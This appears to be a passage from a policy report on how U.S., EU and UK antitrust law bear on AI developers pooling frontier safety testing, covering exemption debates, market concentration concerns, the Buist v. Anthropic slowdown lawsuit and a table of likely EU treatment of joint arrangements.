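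In distillation, one company copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that, because of antitrust concerns, the Forum's members had been very careful even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

This is good evidence that legal advice has limited some cooperation, but weaker evidence that it has limited testing. The Forum's members already pay for joint research, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and METR has assessed four rival developers together. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models away from competitors, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

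Critics of an exemption suspect that the largest developers want protection from competition. FTC chair Ferguson said his personal view was that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time, and that they were seeking barriers to entry to protect their position (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

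By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

Most of this criticism is about slowing development, not sharing testers. A senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name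 of safety.

The experts' middle position seems right for a common fund. A fund that shares methods, pays testers and reports to each developer separately can use the NCRPA and ask for a review letter. It does not need a new exemption unless it also controls when models are released.

### Whether shared standards protect large developers

Even a lawful standard can help the companies that write it. If every frontier model needed a $2 million test and $3 million of paperwork, each model would use up 0.01% of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The smaller company might put off a release, sell itself to a larger rival or stay below the frontier. This concern about costs is separate from Aidan Gomez's complaint, which was about who writes the rules.

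Privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can make a market more concentrated. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues studied how websites in the EU used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, when Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. A week later, the sites used about 15% fewer suppliers, the market had become about 17% more concentrated, and Google's share had grown. But the law applied to companies of every size, whereas most proposals for frontier testing exempt small developers.

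Pooling can also help small developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that shared computing power would support smaller companies. A fund that charged members by size and gave them all the same tools could cost a newcomer less than building its own test system. That would depend on the fee formula and who sat on the board.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

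On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their models more slowly, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs' case starts with a 12 September essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate limits on the rate of progress. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that these statements formed an agreement and that subscribers will now pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) calls this a claim for a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

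Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat this exchange as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Their reading seems unfair to Amodei, since a careful company should ask whether its plans are legal.

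The plaintiffs have no internal documents, and they concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected the models on sale. They must also show that the executives committed their companies to a common plan, and praising a rival's essay may only express an opinion.

The allegations remain unproven. As of 3 October, the companies had not responded to the complaint and the court had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

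Joint testing would not by itself cause the harm the plaintiffs allege. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A shared test can also improve a model without delaying it. For example, Altman's pledge to embed outside evaluators does not limit what OpenAI may build.

A court could easily confuse talks about pooled testing with talks about slowing development. As evidence of an alleged pact to slow development, the plaintiffs cite regular meetings between the companies since July and OpenAI's confirmation that it was working with Anthropic and Google. Those contacts overlap with the talks about a standards body. Developers that want to pool testing should keep it out of any meeting about the pace of progress, follow a written agenda and have a competition lawyer present.

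### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition by their object or their effect. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is so harmful by nature that the European Commission need not prove its effects. This is similar to the American *per se* rule, but under EU law companies can defend any agreement by showing that it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

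| Arrangement | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Usually lawful if anyone can help to write the standard and use it on fair terms, and nobody has to follow it |
| Paying into an independent fund | Usually lawful, but the automatic exemption for joint research between competitors stops at a combined market share of 25% |
| Buying tests jointly | Usually lawful if the group has no more than 15% of the buying and selling markets; above that, the effects decide |
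| Sharing results on unreleased models | Risky, because a single exchange about future plans can break the law |
| Refusing to deal with uncertified rivals | Probably unlawful if the companies act together and the criteria are secret or biased |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Probably a restriction by object, with a difficult defence |

A car emissions case shows how safety cooperation can break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. A shared AI test should therefore set a minimum standard that developers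 are free to exceed.

European courts have been somewhat more open than American ones to public-interest arguments. In 2002 the EU's highest court let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. The court made clear in 2023 that this reasoning does not apply to restrictions "by object", meaning agreements that by their nature harm competition. The reasoning would therefore help a fund's certification rules more than a pact to delay releases.

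British law still closely follows the EU's, but the national regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has gone further on the environment. Since 2023 companies have been able to discuss a planned green agreement with the regulator informally, and it has promised not to fine them if they follow its advice. There seems to be no equivalent for AI safety, but the regulator could extend the policy without waiting for a new exemption.

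An exemption from American antitrust law would not protect a fund from European or British competition law. The European Commission and the British regulator can both act against foreign companies whose agreements affect their markets. They can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or $5 billion for a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion.
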